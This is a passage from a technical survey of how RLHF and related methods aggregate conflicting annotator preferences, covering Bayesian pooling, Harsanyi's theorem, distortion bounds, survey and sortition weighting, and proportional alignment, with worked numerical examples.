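Suppose all 70 annotators from A vote for the new response and all 30 from B vote against it. If the prior odds are even and β and d both equal 1, the sum is 70 − 30 = 40. The odds that A's reward function is the right one are then e^40 to one, or about 200 quadrillion to one.

Suppose the developer sets β at 3 for group B, perhaps because its members took more time over their answers. With the same votes, the sum becomes 70 − 90 = −20, and the odds are about 485 million to one that B's reward function is right. The result switches to B when its β passes 2.33, and the posterior shows serious doubt only in a narrow band around that value. Since estimates of β are rough, and reliability and strength of preference are hard to tell apart, a developer could easily choose a β on either side of 2.33.

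More data increases the false certainty. If 51 annotators out of 100 favour the new response, the posterior odds in its favour are e^2 to one, or about 7 to one. If 5,100 out of 10,000 favour it, the odds are e^200 to one. The population is equally divided in both cases, but each additional label counts as evidence about which side is correct.

The developer can't detect the problem from the totals either. If A's reward function were the only one, and β and d were both 1, the developer would expect only about 73 votes in 100 for the new response, because people sometimes choose against their own preference. Seventy is well within the normal range. The developer would have to notice that the same 30 people dissent on one prompt after another, which requires a record of who gave each label.

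Allowing more than two candidates removes the extreme odds but not the underlying problem. If every gap is allowed and the prior is flat, the posterior after 100 votes centres on the pooled Bradley–Terry fit, a gap of 0.85, which predicts a 70% vote. Its standard deviation is about 0.22. This standard deviation measures uncertainty about one number and shrinks as labels accumulate, so it does not measure how far apart the two groups are.

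The mistake is to assume that everyone's choices reflect one reward function. Bayes' rule itself is applied correctly. Jeon and colleagues do not claim that their formula settles conflicts between people, and they call ethical preference aggregation an open problem.

### Keeping both rewards in play when sources conflict

The same difficulty can arise with a single person. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants healthy avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inferring her preference from her words gives high confidence in toast, while inferring it from her actions gives high confidence in cake. At least one of these inferences relies on a wrong model of how Alice's behaviour relates to her wishes. Because every candidate reward function gets a very low probability from at least one source,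 multiplying the two likelihoods and rescaling the products to sum to one yields a distribution that probably means little.

A simple form of Bayesian pooling illustrates the problem. Suppose two sources each report the true reward plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. The posterior is then centred halfway between the two reports, and its standard deviation is 0.71 however far apart they are. If the reports are +1 and −4, the values the two groups put on the new response in the running example, the posterior is centred on −1.5. Each group's actual value is 3.5 standard deviations from that centre, so the posterior gives almost no probability to either. Trusting the second source less, with a standard deviation of 2, moves the centre to 0, the point where the choice between the two responses changes.

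Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that conflicting sources should leave the learner with a wider range of possible rewards. They have in mind an agent that can ask further questions later and should avoid irreversible actions in the meantime. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they propose four desiderata:

1. The distribution should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
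2. It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, a flight of middling price and length may be what she wants.
3. It should be informative about behaviour. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the distribution should too.
4. It should be balanced, so that the behaviour favoured by each source is about equally likely.

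The Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) algorithm mixes the sources' behaviour instead of their rewards. It first draws a random share between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of action sequences, taking that share from an agent that pursues the first reward and the rest from an agent that pursues the second. Finally, it finds the single reward function that best explains the mixed set, treating the set as demonstrations from one person. Repeating these steps many times gives a distribution over reward functions.

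Every reward function that MIRD produces leads to average behaviour between the behaviours of the two sources, so acting on any of them is no worse, by the true reward, than acting on the worse of the two sources. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates agents for the two original rewards and for all the feature-by-feature mixtures in the first desideratum. The table compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with Gaussian pooling and with adding the two rewards.

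| Desideratum | Adding the rewards | Gaussian pooling | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every feature-by-feature mixture | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Includes intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preserves behaviour the sources agree on | In part | No | Yes | Weakest version only |
| Balances the two sources' behaviour | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No method met all four in full, because the first and third conflict. In a toy kitchen, for example, an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but gave up pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because one of the mixtures combines one source's low weight on cake with the other's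 low weight on toast, which makes pasta the best dish. Whether the agent should give up pasta depends on how much the developer trusts the sources where they agree.

Gaussian pooling failed at an easier task. When both sources favoured cake, with rewards of 1 and about 0.1, the agent did not bake a cake. The posterior for cake's reward had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left about a 22% chance that cake was bad. In another test, one source favoured toast and the other favoured cake, but the reward for toast was much larger. Adding the rewards always led the agent to make toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward was least likely to determine the agent's choice, although the agent sometimes did nothing.

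These results come from a small grid in which the algorithm knew the effect of every action. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that in realistic settings, sampling even one reward function could take a prohibitive amount of computation. Keeping options open is also harder for a chatbot. It can sometimes ask what the user wants, but a college-admissions chatbot must eventually either mention the Pell Grant or leave it out.

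If the two sources are groups of people, MIRD's average mixing share also acts as a group weight, because the average behaviour across its reward functions mixes the two sources in that proportion. By default, each source gets a half. For groups of 70 and 30 people, a developer could keep the default or change the larger group's average share to 0.7, and the algorithm provides no basis for choosing between them.

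### Estimating a separate reward for each group

A more direct response drops the assumption of a single reward function. A hierarchical model gives each group its own reward function and assumes that these functions are scattered around a common mean. The model keeps its estimate for a group close to that group's own labels when there is plenty of data, and pulls the estimate towards the mean when there is little. Each group's estimate therefore draws on data from the others, so the developer need not choose between pooling all the groups and modelling each one separately.

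With numerical ratings and Gaussian noise, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own mean rating and the common mean:

estimate = (n/s × group's mean rating + 1/t × common mean) / (n/s + 1/t)

Here n is the number of labels from the group, s is the variance of the noise in each label, and t is the variance between groups. Reliability now determines how far to trust a group's labels as evidence about that group.

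Suppose group B has given the new response five ratings with a mean of −4. The noise variance is 10, the variance between groups is 1, and the common mean is +1. B's own ratings get a weight of 5/10 = 0.5 and the common mean gets a weight of 1, so the estimate is

(0.5 × −4 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = −0.67

The estimated loss is a sixth of what B's annotators reported. If A's value is +1 and the group weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted total is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.67 = +0.5, and training favours the new response. With B's reported value of −4, the total would be −0.5. If B's mean rating stayed at −4, B would need more than 20 labels to make the total negative. A small group can therefore lose a decision because it supplied few labels, even when the developer has fixed its weight at 0.3.

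This pull towards the mean is often sensible. Five noisy ratings are weak evidence, and if groups usually differ little, moving extreme estimates inwards reduces the average error across groups. But it makes the estimate less accurate for a group that really is unusual. The result is also sensitive to the variance between groups. If that variance were 6 instead of 1, the estimate for B would be −2.75 and the standard response would win. The developer has to estimate the variance from the groups in the data, and two or three groups are too few to estimate it well. Here 1 seems too low, because B's mean rating is 2.9 standard deviations from the model's prediction. Collecting more labels from B would help more than debating the variance, since with 50 labels the estimate is already −3.17.

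Even good estimates of what each group wants don't determine which response to give when the groups want different ones. A defender of Bayesian pooling can reply that there is still a single reward to find, society's reward, and that each group's reward is one part of it. If society's reward is the weighted sum w × A's reward + (1 − w) × B's reward, the group posteriors give a posterior for it. Suppose A's value is known to be +1 and B's is estimated at −0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.82. At w = 0.7, the sum is estimated at +0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the new response is better with a probability of about 98%. At w = 0.4, the estimate is zero and the probability is 50%.

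This is a coherent way to use uncertain estimates, but it needs a value for w. The developer could treat w as another unknown and give it a prior, but the annotators' labels would not narrow it down. What A's annotators choose depends on A's reward and their own β, and the same is true for B, so the labels are equally probable whatever w is. Unless the prior already links w to what the groups want, the posterior for w equals the prior after any number of labels. Some theories shift weight towards people whose beliefs about the world prove accurate, but they also need starting weights, which have to come from a view about how much each person or group ought to count.

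## The view that everyone's preferences should count equally

The most common view is that everyone's preferences should count equally. A developer who accepts this view tries to make the model give the response with the highest average utility, which means weighting each group by its share of the people. In the two-group example, the model should therefore keep the standard response, even though 70% of people prefer the new one.

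The average reflects both how many people gain or lose and how much. Suppose someone had to choose between the two responses before finding out which member of the population they were. They would face a 70% chance of gaining 1 and a 30% chance of losing 4, an expected loss of 0.5. Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would judge every policy this way and would therefore maximise average utility.

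Maximising the average on each prompt also has a practical justification when a model answers many prompts. If everyone is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and the stakes vary in much the same way for all, nearly everyone does better in the long run than if the model followed the majority. The argument fails if the same people keep losing.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the step to equal weights

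Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

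The premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, society's utility for an option depends only on the list of people's utilities for it. Each person's utility for a coin toss between two options is halfway between their utilities for those options, and society's utility for the toss is halfway between its own utilities for them. Society's utility must therefore change in a straight line between any two lists of individual utilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

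The premises do not require equal weights. A weight of 0.7 for group A satisfies all three, but so does 0.9, and at 0.9 the new response scores +0.5 and wins. Even a weight of 1 satisfies them, because A is indifferent whenever everyone is. A stronger third premise, that society prefers an option if someone prefers it and nobody opposes it, makes every weight positive but does not determine their sizes.

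The extra step is impartiality between persons, which means that swapping two people's utilities should not change society's ranking. Suppose one response is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second, and another is worth the reverse. An impartial society is indifferent between the two responses, so it must give both people equal weight.

Weighting people equally is different from weighting groups equally. Group A has 2.3 times as many members as group B, so if each group had a weight of 0.5, each member of B would count 2.3 times as much as a member of A. Weighting people equally also requires a common unit of utility. The theorem doesn't provide one, because doubling the scale of one person's utility and halving their weight leaves society's ranking unchanged.

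Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that if two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, yet the equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same either way. Defenders can reply that if people care about fair procedures, their utilities should reflect that.

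Shirali and colleagues argue that only weighted sums of rewards make the training problem well defined, and they take the equally weighted average as the natural target. They think unequal weights need strong justification. But they call the choice of weights a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Why anonymous comparisons do not reveal the average

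Even a developer who is certain that everyone should count equally may be unable to find the response with the highest average utility. The two populations below produce the same data if each person labels one pair and the developer doesn't know who gave which label.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the new response | +1 for 70% of people, −4 for 30% | +0.07 for everyone |
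| Share choosing the new response | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Average utility of the new response | −0.5 | +0.07 |

The developer should keep the standard response in the first population and switch to the new one in the second. More labels of this kind would only make the 51.7% estimate more precise. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about annotators, no method can learn the ranking of responses by average utility for every population. This holds for any continuous curve relating utilities to choices.

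Comparing more responses does not solve the problem either. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct populations in which every pair of responses splits the vote evenly, although one response is far better on average than the rest. Utilities in the paper range from 0 to 1, so the rationality parameter β measures how consistently someone chooses a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0.

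Take β = 5, and suppose that about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special response is compared with another, the minority chooses it 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses the other response 62.2% of the time, so the combined choices split 50 to 50. Every other pair also splits 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other response, but the data look the same whichever response is special, so the developer can only guess which one it is.

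### How much average utility the developer can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility a policy could have achieved divided by the average utility of the policy that training produced. A method's distortion is its worst result over all possible populations. With one comparison per person and enough responses to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below

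(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The bound comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. At β = 5, a person whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.01 chooses the better one with a probability about 0.0125 above one half, or 1.25 per unit of utility. If the utilities differ by 1, the probability is only 0.49 above one half. Mild preferences therefore produce up to 2.53 times as many votes per unit of utility as strong ones, which is the bound at β = 5.

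Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. A pooled reward model can do worse because it follows the Borda count.

| β | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
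| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limits in the last column apply only if the policy can move any distance from the starting model. If it has to stay close, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never gives c, so training can only shift the policy between a and b. Most people strongly prefer c to both and mildly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority strongly prefers b. Both a and b rarely beat c, so the minority's votes are enough to give b a higher score than a. The policy then moves to b, although a has a far higher average utility.

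These are worst cases, and in the simulations pooled training made errors on roughly one pair in ten. But the two-group example comes fairly close to the worst case. On the scale from 0 to 1, with β = 4, group A values the new response at 0.25 and the standard one at 0, while group B values them at 0 and 1. The averages are 0.175 for the new response and 0.30 for the standard one. Pooled training picks the new response, which gives a distortion of 1.71, and the best guarantee at this β is 2.07. Nash learning also picks the new response, because with two responses it follows the majority.

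A weakness of distortion is that the ratio depends on where zero is set. If A valued the two responses at 1 and 0.75 instead of 0.25 and 0, every choice would stay the same, but the distortion would fall from 1.71 to 1.18.

### Keeping track of who gave each label

The two populations in the first table produce different labels if the same person labels more than once. Suppose each annotator judges the pair twice, and the random part of their choice is independent each time. In the first population, 37.4% of annotators pick the new response both times, because most of A's members are fairly consistent. In the second, 26.7% do, because everyone is close to indifferent.

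Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of a person with average utilities. The correction adds a term for how much people vary:

P(first preferred) ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V

Here d is the average utility difference between the two responses, σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, and V is the variance of the utility difference across people. To estimate V, the developer trains a second model on pairs of labels from the same person to predict how often one person would prefer the first response both times. Subtracting the square of the overall share who prefer the first response from this prediction gives the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing that variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into units of utility. The developer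 needs to know that two labels came from the same person, but not who that person was.

In a synthetic test with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle of the range, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility. The correction worked even better when set above its theoretically recommended strength.

The approximation is reliable only when people differ moderately, and in the two-group example they differ by 5. At the recommended strength, average differences of +0.12 and −2.04 fit the data equally well, although the true value is −0.5. Doubling the strength leaves a single solution, −0.98, which is too far from zero but does favour the right response. However, the developer cannot tell from the data which strength to use. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the estimated variance too large.

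With richer data, a developer can calculate the average exactly. Suppose a panel with one member of every type labels each pair of responses, and the developer trains only on pairs where the whole panel agrees. Shirali and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that a unanimous panel chose the first response equal the sum of its members' utility differences. For a panel of seven people from A and three from B, the sum is 7 × 1 − 3 × 4 = −5, and dividing by ten gives the correct average of −0.5.

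However, this panel would agree on the pair only about once in 10,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the correct policy in the limit must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. In their test on chatbot responses, they avoided discarding pairs by redrawing the simulated users' answers until all three types agreed, which a developer can't do with real annotators.

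A developer who wants to use all the labels therefore has to give up either exactness or direct training. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average, and running DPO. This method uses all the data and converges to the right answer if the developer can identify the types and learn each type's reward, but it requires training and storing several models.

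Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy whose responses depend on the user's groups, which may overlap. This requires knowing each user's groups when the model is in use. With enough data, the policy meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every named group at once, using only one comparison per person. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. In the two-group example, such a policy could give A the new response and B the standard one, for an average utility of 0.7. This gain is not possible when everyone must receive the same response.

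### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a remedy that needs no information about annotators. It assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so for each person who values a response above the average by some amount, another values it below the average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority prefers whichever response in a pair has the higher average utility.

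The pooled fit can go wrong even then, because it is optimised to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that records only whether the reward model and the annotator rank a pair in the same order. A reward model that minimises this loss agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible, giving more weight to pairs with larger majorities. Because the loss jumps between two values, it has no slope for training to follow, so the implementation uses a smooth approximation.

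The test used the same 200 simulated personas used to show the pooled fit's errors, with 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each response, and the experimenters fitted a utility function to each persona. They compared the direction of the learned preferences with that of the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The sign estimator reduced the error from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the average on individual pairs from 12% to 8%. When the experimenters increased the variance between personas twelvefold, disagreement was 11.2% for the sign estimator and 18.2% for the pooled fit.

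The personas' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. It also did better than sorting annotators into segments, which requires a record of who gave each label. But the personas were fairly alike, differing by about 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer a response, and all their answers came from one language model.

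The sign estimator still picks the wrong response in the two-group example, because it follows the slight majority for the new response. The two groups are far from symmetric around the average of −0.5, with A's members 1.5 above it and B's 3.5 below. On a single pair, the sign estimator can never improve on the pooled fit, because both rank the majority's choice higher. It has an advantage only when one scoring function has to fit many pairs at once. Average utility and majority rule disagree mainly when a mild majority faces a minority with much more at stake, and the symmetry assumption also fails in that case.

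### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what happens when two parties share a machine but disagree about how the world works. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy could improve on for one party without making the other worse off, as each party judges it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, developed the result further. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it chooses at every step the action that maximises

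w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(U₂)

P₁ is the probability of the machine's observations so far, given its actions, under the first party's beliefs. E₁(U₁) is the first party's expected utility from the action, under those same beliefs. The condition works backwards from the last step, because each expectation assumes that the machine will follow the same rule later. Each party's weight is in effect multiplied by how well that party predicted the observations, just as Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis.

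Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The robot therefore gives a red cake to Alice and, by the same calculation, a green one to Bob. Before the color is known, each expects a utility of 27 from this policy but only 20 from an equal split. Critch and Russell prove that no policy with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

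Equal starting weights therefore do not stay equal. If one party gives a probability of 0.6 to each of five observations and the other gives 0.4, the ratio of their weights becomes 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and the better predictor ends with 88% of the weight. In the two-group example, A starts with a weight of 0.7, and the new response wins once that weight passes 0.8. This happens if A gave the observations, taken together, just over 1.7 times the probability that B did. A could therefore win a dispute about values because it was right about unrelated facts.

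Someone who wants to maximise average utility has a good reason to refuse this bet. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while sharing the cake produces 40. The choice that is Pareto optimal by each party's own beliefs therefore doesn't maximise the average utility that people actually receive here.

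Critch's case for letting the weights shift is strongest for parties who can refuse to cooperate, such as two countries deciding whether to share an AI system or build rival ones. They are more likely to cooperate if each expects to gain more from a policy that shifts weight toward the party whose predictions prove more accurate. The case is weaker for annotators, who neither negotiate over the policy nor agree to bet their influence on their predictions. Even for parties who do negotiate, Critch's result does not justify equal starting weights. Critch points out that a policy serving only the first party is also Pareto optimal, so the starting weights have to come from bargaining or from a principle such as impartiality.

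## The view that weights should match the population the model serves

Impartiality between persons requires a developer to count everyone equally, but it does not specify who "everyone" includes. A developer who gives each annotator the same weight is counting the people who happened to be available. On the representation view, a model should reflect its target population, the people it is meant to serve, so a group's weight should equal its share of that population, whatever its share of the annotators.

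The view applies to written rules as well as to annotators. Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues object in *EGGROLL-IPO* that the leading AI companies train models to follow documents written in-house, although nothing technical stops them from using the preferences of the people their models serve.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of annotators matters. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider. PRISM links every rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. Its British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Outside those two countries, Kirk and colleagues balanced the number of participants by region. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the dataset as a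 whole still overrepresents white, Western and educated people.

In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small panel from the American sample, let its average ratings choose one of the 21 models, and measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 10 or 20 chose a poorer model more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants did slightly better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole, but worse for its non-white members. No panel could have chosen a model that most people preferred, because even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when up to four models answered.

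### The survey-sampling weight

Opinion pollsters also work with samples that do not match the public, and they have a standard correction. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply it to annotators:

weight of each annotator in group g = g's share of the target population / g's share of the annotators

Suppose the two-group pool has 85 annotators from A and 15 from B, and the target population is 70% A and 30% B. Each A annotator gets a weight of 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82, and each B annotator gets 0.30/0.15 = 2. The 85 annotators from A then count as 70 people and the 15 from B as 30. If annotators report their utilities as numbers, the new response's score falls from +0.25 to −0.5, and training keeps the standard response.

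Unequal weights make the result less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted annotators who would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights = 100² / (85 × 0.82² + 15 × 2²) ≈ 85

The correction reduces the effective sample from 100 annotators to 85, which is a small loss. The loss is much larger when a group is nearly absent. With 99 annotators from A and one from B, the single B annotator gets a weight of 30 and the effective sample is about 11. That person's answers would then make up 30% of the objective, even if they were careless.

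When annotators compare responses, correcting the sample may not change which response wins. In a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, the correction lowers the new response's share of the choices from 62.4% to 51.7%, so it still wins. Sampling weights correct the number of people on each side, but pooled training still underweights strong preferences.

Eckman and colleagues tested the correction on 3,000 tweets. They simulated two equally common types of annotator, one more likely to call a tweet offensive, and trained a small language model to predict the share of people who would find each tweet offensive. When the more sensitive type was under-represented, the predictions were further from the true shares, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating that type's labels until both types were equally represented reduced the error to about what a balanced pool gave.

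Accuracy on yes-or-no labels barely differed between the pools, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which annotators reported in only about 17% of labels, the correction did not improve results on the full set of tweets, but it looked more useful on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly. The simulation was also a favourable test, because an annotator's type was the only systematic reason for disagreement.

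### Choosing annotators by lottery

People in a real target population differ in many attributes at once, and a pool of annotators may contain nobody with some combinations of them. Sana and colleagues handle this with a four-step procedure that uses sortition, the selection by lot that organisers of citizens' assemblies use.

1. **Set quotas.** For each category of the seven attributes, the panel's share must be within 10% of the category's share among American adults. A category that makes up 30% of adults must fill between 40 and 47 of the 145 places. "Other" and "prefer not to say" have no quota.
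2. **Build a lottery over panels.** An algorithm called LEXIMIN gives a probability to each of a set of panels that meet the quotas. It chooses the probabilities to make the smallest chance that any annotator has of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Annotators with identical attributes get identical chances.
3. **Work out each annotator's chance.** This is the total probability of all the panels that include the annotator. The chances add up to 145, because every panel has 145 places.
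4. **Train the model.** The hard panel is a single draw from the lottery, and training uses only its members' comparisons. The soft panel keeps all the annotators and weights each one by their chance of selection.

The hard and soft panels have the same objective on average. If an annotator's average loss is L and their chance of selection is π, the hard panel's objective multiplies L by 1/145 when the lottery picks the annotator and by 0 otherwise, which averages to π/145 over many draws. The soft panel's objective also multiplies L by π/145, because it weights L by π and divides by the sum of all the chances, which is 145. Training on one hard panel may still produce a different model from training on the weighted pool.

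In the two-group pool, a panel that is exactly 70% A and 30% B can have at most 50 members, because only 15 annotators come from B. A panel of that size includes all 15 of them and 35 of the 85 from A, so the chance of selection is 1 for B and 0.41 for A. The ratio is 2.43, the same as for the survey weights of 2 and 0.82. With one attribute and exact quotas, soft-panel weighting therefore gives the groups the same relative weights as the survey correction. Soft-panel weighting has an effective sample of 85, while the hard panel has only 50 annotators.

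Sana and colleagues set quotas for one attribute at a time, so the quotas didn't control combinations of attributes. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 even if everyone over 65 were a man.

### What happened when the lottery weighted the training data

Sana and colleagues trained Meta's 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO on 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 PRISM annotators. The hard panel's 145 members had supplied 5,737 of these comparisons. The researchers tested the models against 75 principles that a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the trained models' answers five times per question. The table gives the results for the largest Llama model.

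| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard panel against the full pool | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |
| Soft panel against the full pool | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's US census-matched sample | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% |

The smaller models finished in the same order, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew with model size.

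Representativeness cannot easily explain why the hard panel did so much better than the soft one. The two have the same objective on average, and the soft panel had ten times as much data. One possible explanation is that the hard-panel model saw its data more often. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the hard-panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the full-pool model went through its data twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model with fewer updates and the ranking did not change, but that still meant about 12 passes. The model trained on the census-matched sample, another small dataset, also ranked above the soft-panel model. The hard panel may also have been a lucky draw, since they trained on only one.

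The soft panel is a better test of the weights because it used the same comparisons as the full pool. Its lead is small, and the weights may not account for all of it, because Sana and colleagues also divided by label volume for the soft panel but not for the full pool.

Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about Americans. Only 56 of the hard panel's 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. The quotas covered attributes such as age and religion but not country, so a British annotator could fill an American's place. GPT-5.2's five rankings of each set of answers agreed closely with one another, but the American public might still rank the answers differently.

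A later conference version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and concludes that the benefit depends on the dataset. The hard panel gives the best result on PRISM, but the soft panel is more competitive where selecting a panel would discard much of the higher-quality data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also uses PRISM, with simulated annotators. Its preliminary analysis supports the more modest claim that a panel's make-up and voting rule can change the outcome substantially, particularly when members' preferences differ a lot.

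### Proportional weights do not give proportional outcomes

A weighted objective usually has one best response, and training pushes the policy to give that response almost always, so a group with 30% of the weight does not get its preferred response 30% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of nearly equal size that want opposite responses. Without a drift penalty, both a pooled reward model and Nash learning give the slightly larger group's response every time, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes reverses the result.

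The drift penalty softens this by an amount that depends on its strength, λ. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and 70% of annotators choose the first. With λ = 1, DPO produces a policy that gives the first response 70% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the value Sana and colleagues used, the odds of the first response rise to (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, so the policy gives it 99.98% of the time.

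Kim and colleagues aim for proportional outcomes directly. They group people by their favourite response and want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. Their method satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if people move a response up their rankings, the policy does not give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone ranks one response above another, the policy gives the first at least as often as the second.
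- **Population-proportional alignment:** the policy gives each response at least a fraction α of the time that its share of first places would justify. At α = 1 the match is exact.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

Borda count and Nash learning both violate the last two. A simple rule that satisfies all four is to pick a person at random and give their favourite response. However, the developer would need to know everyone's favourite, and comparisons do not reveal it. Suppose half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. People split 50 to 50 on every pair, and b is nobody's favourite. If instead all six possible rankings are equally common, the splits are the same, but b is the favourite of a third of the population.

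Comparisons set an upper limit on each group's size. People who rank response a first will choose it over every alternative, so their share of the population cannot exceed the lowest share that a receives against any one alternative. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every response and make the policy's probability of producing each response proportional to its limit.

In the earlier three-response example, 55% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 45% rank them b, c, a. The worst head-to-head results are 55% for a, 45% for b and 0% for c. The policy outputs a 55% of the time, b 45% of the time and c never, which matches the annotators' first choices. Adding c changed the winner under Borda count, but it doesn't here. The match is also exact whenever there are only two responses.

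When every pair of three responses splits evenly, each response has a limit of 50% and the policy gives each a third of the time. This is correct for the population with six rankings. In the population with two, b appears a third of the time although nobody ranks it first, while a and c each get two-thirds of their share. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is two-thirds for three responses.

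In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave the worst-represented group 49% of its proportional share, compared with nothing under a pooled reward model. But the policy's choice beat a randomly chosen film in only 60% of comparisons, against 78% for the pooled model. A developer can adjust a setting to move between these two results.

The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences about colours. The proportional method gave the worst-represented group only 9% of its share, and DPO gave it almost nothing. But DPO's responses beat the original model's in 86% of comparisons, against 62% for the proportional method. In a test on writing style, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the annotators, the proportional method raised the worst-represented group's share from 38% to 50% with little loss in win rate.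 The two methods performed almost equally when the simulated groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted.

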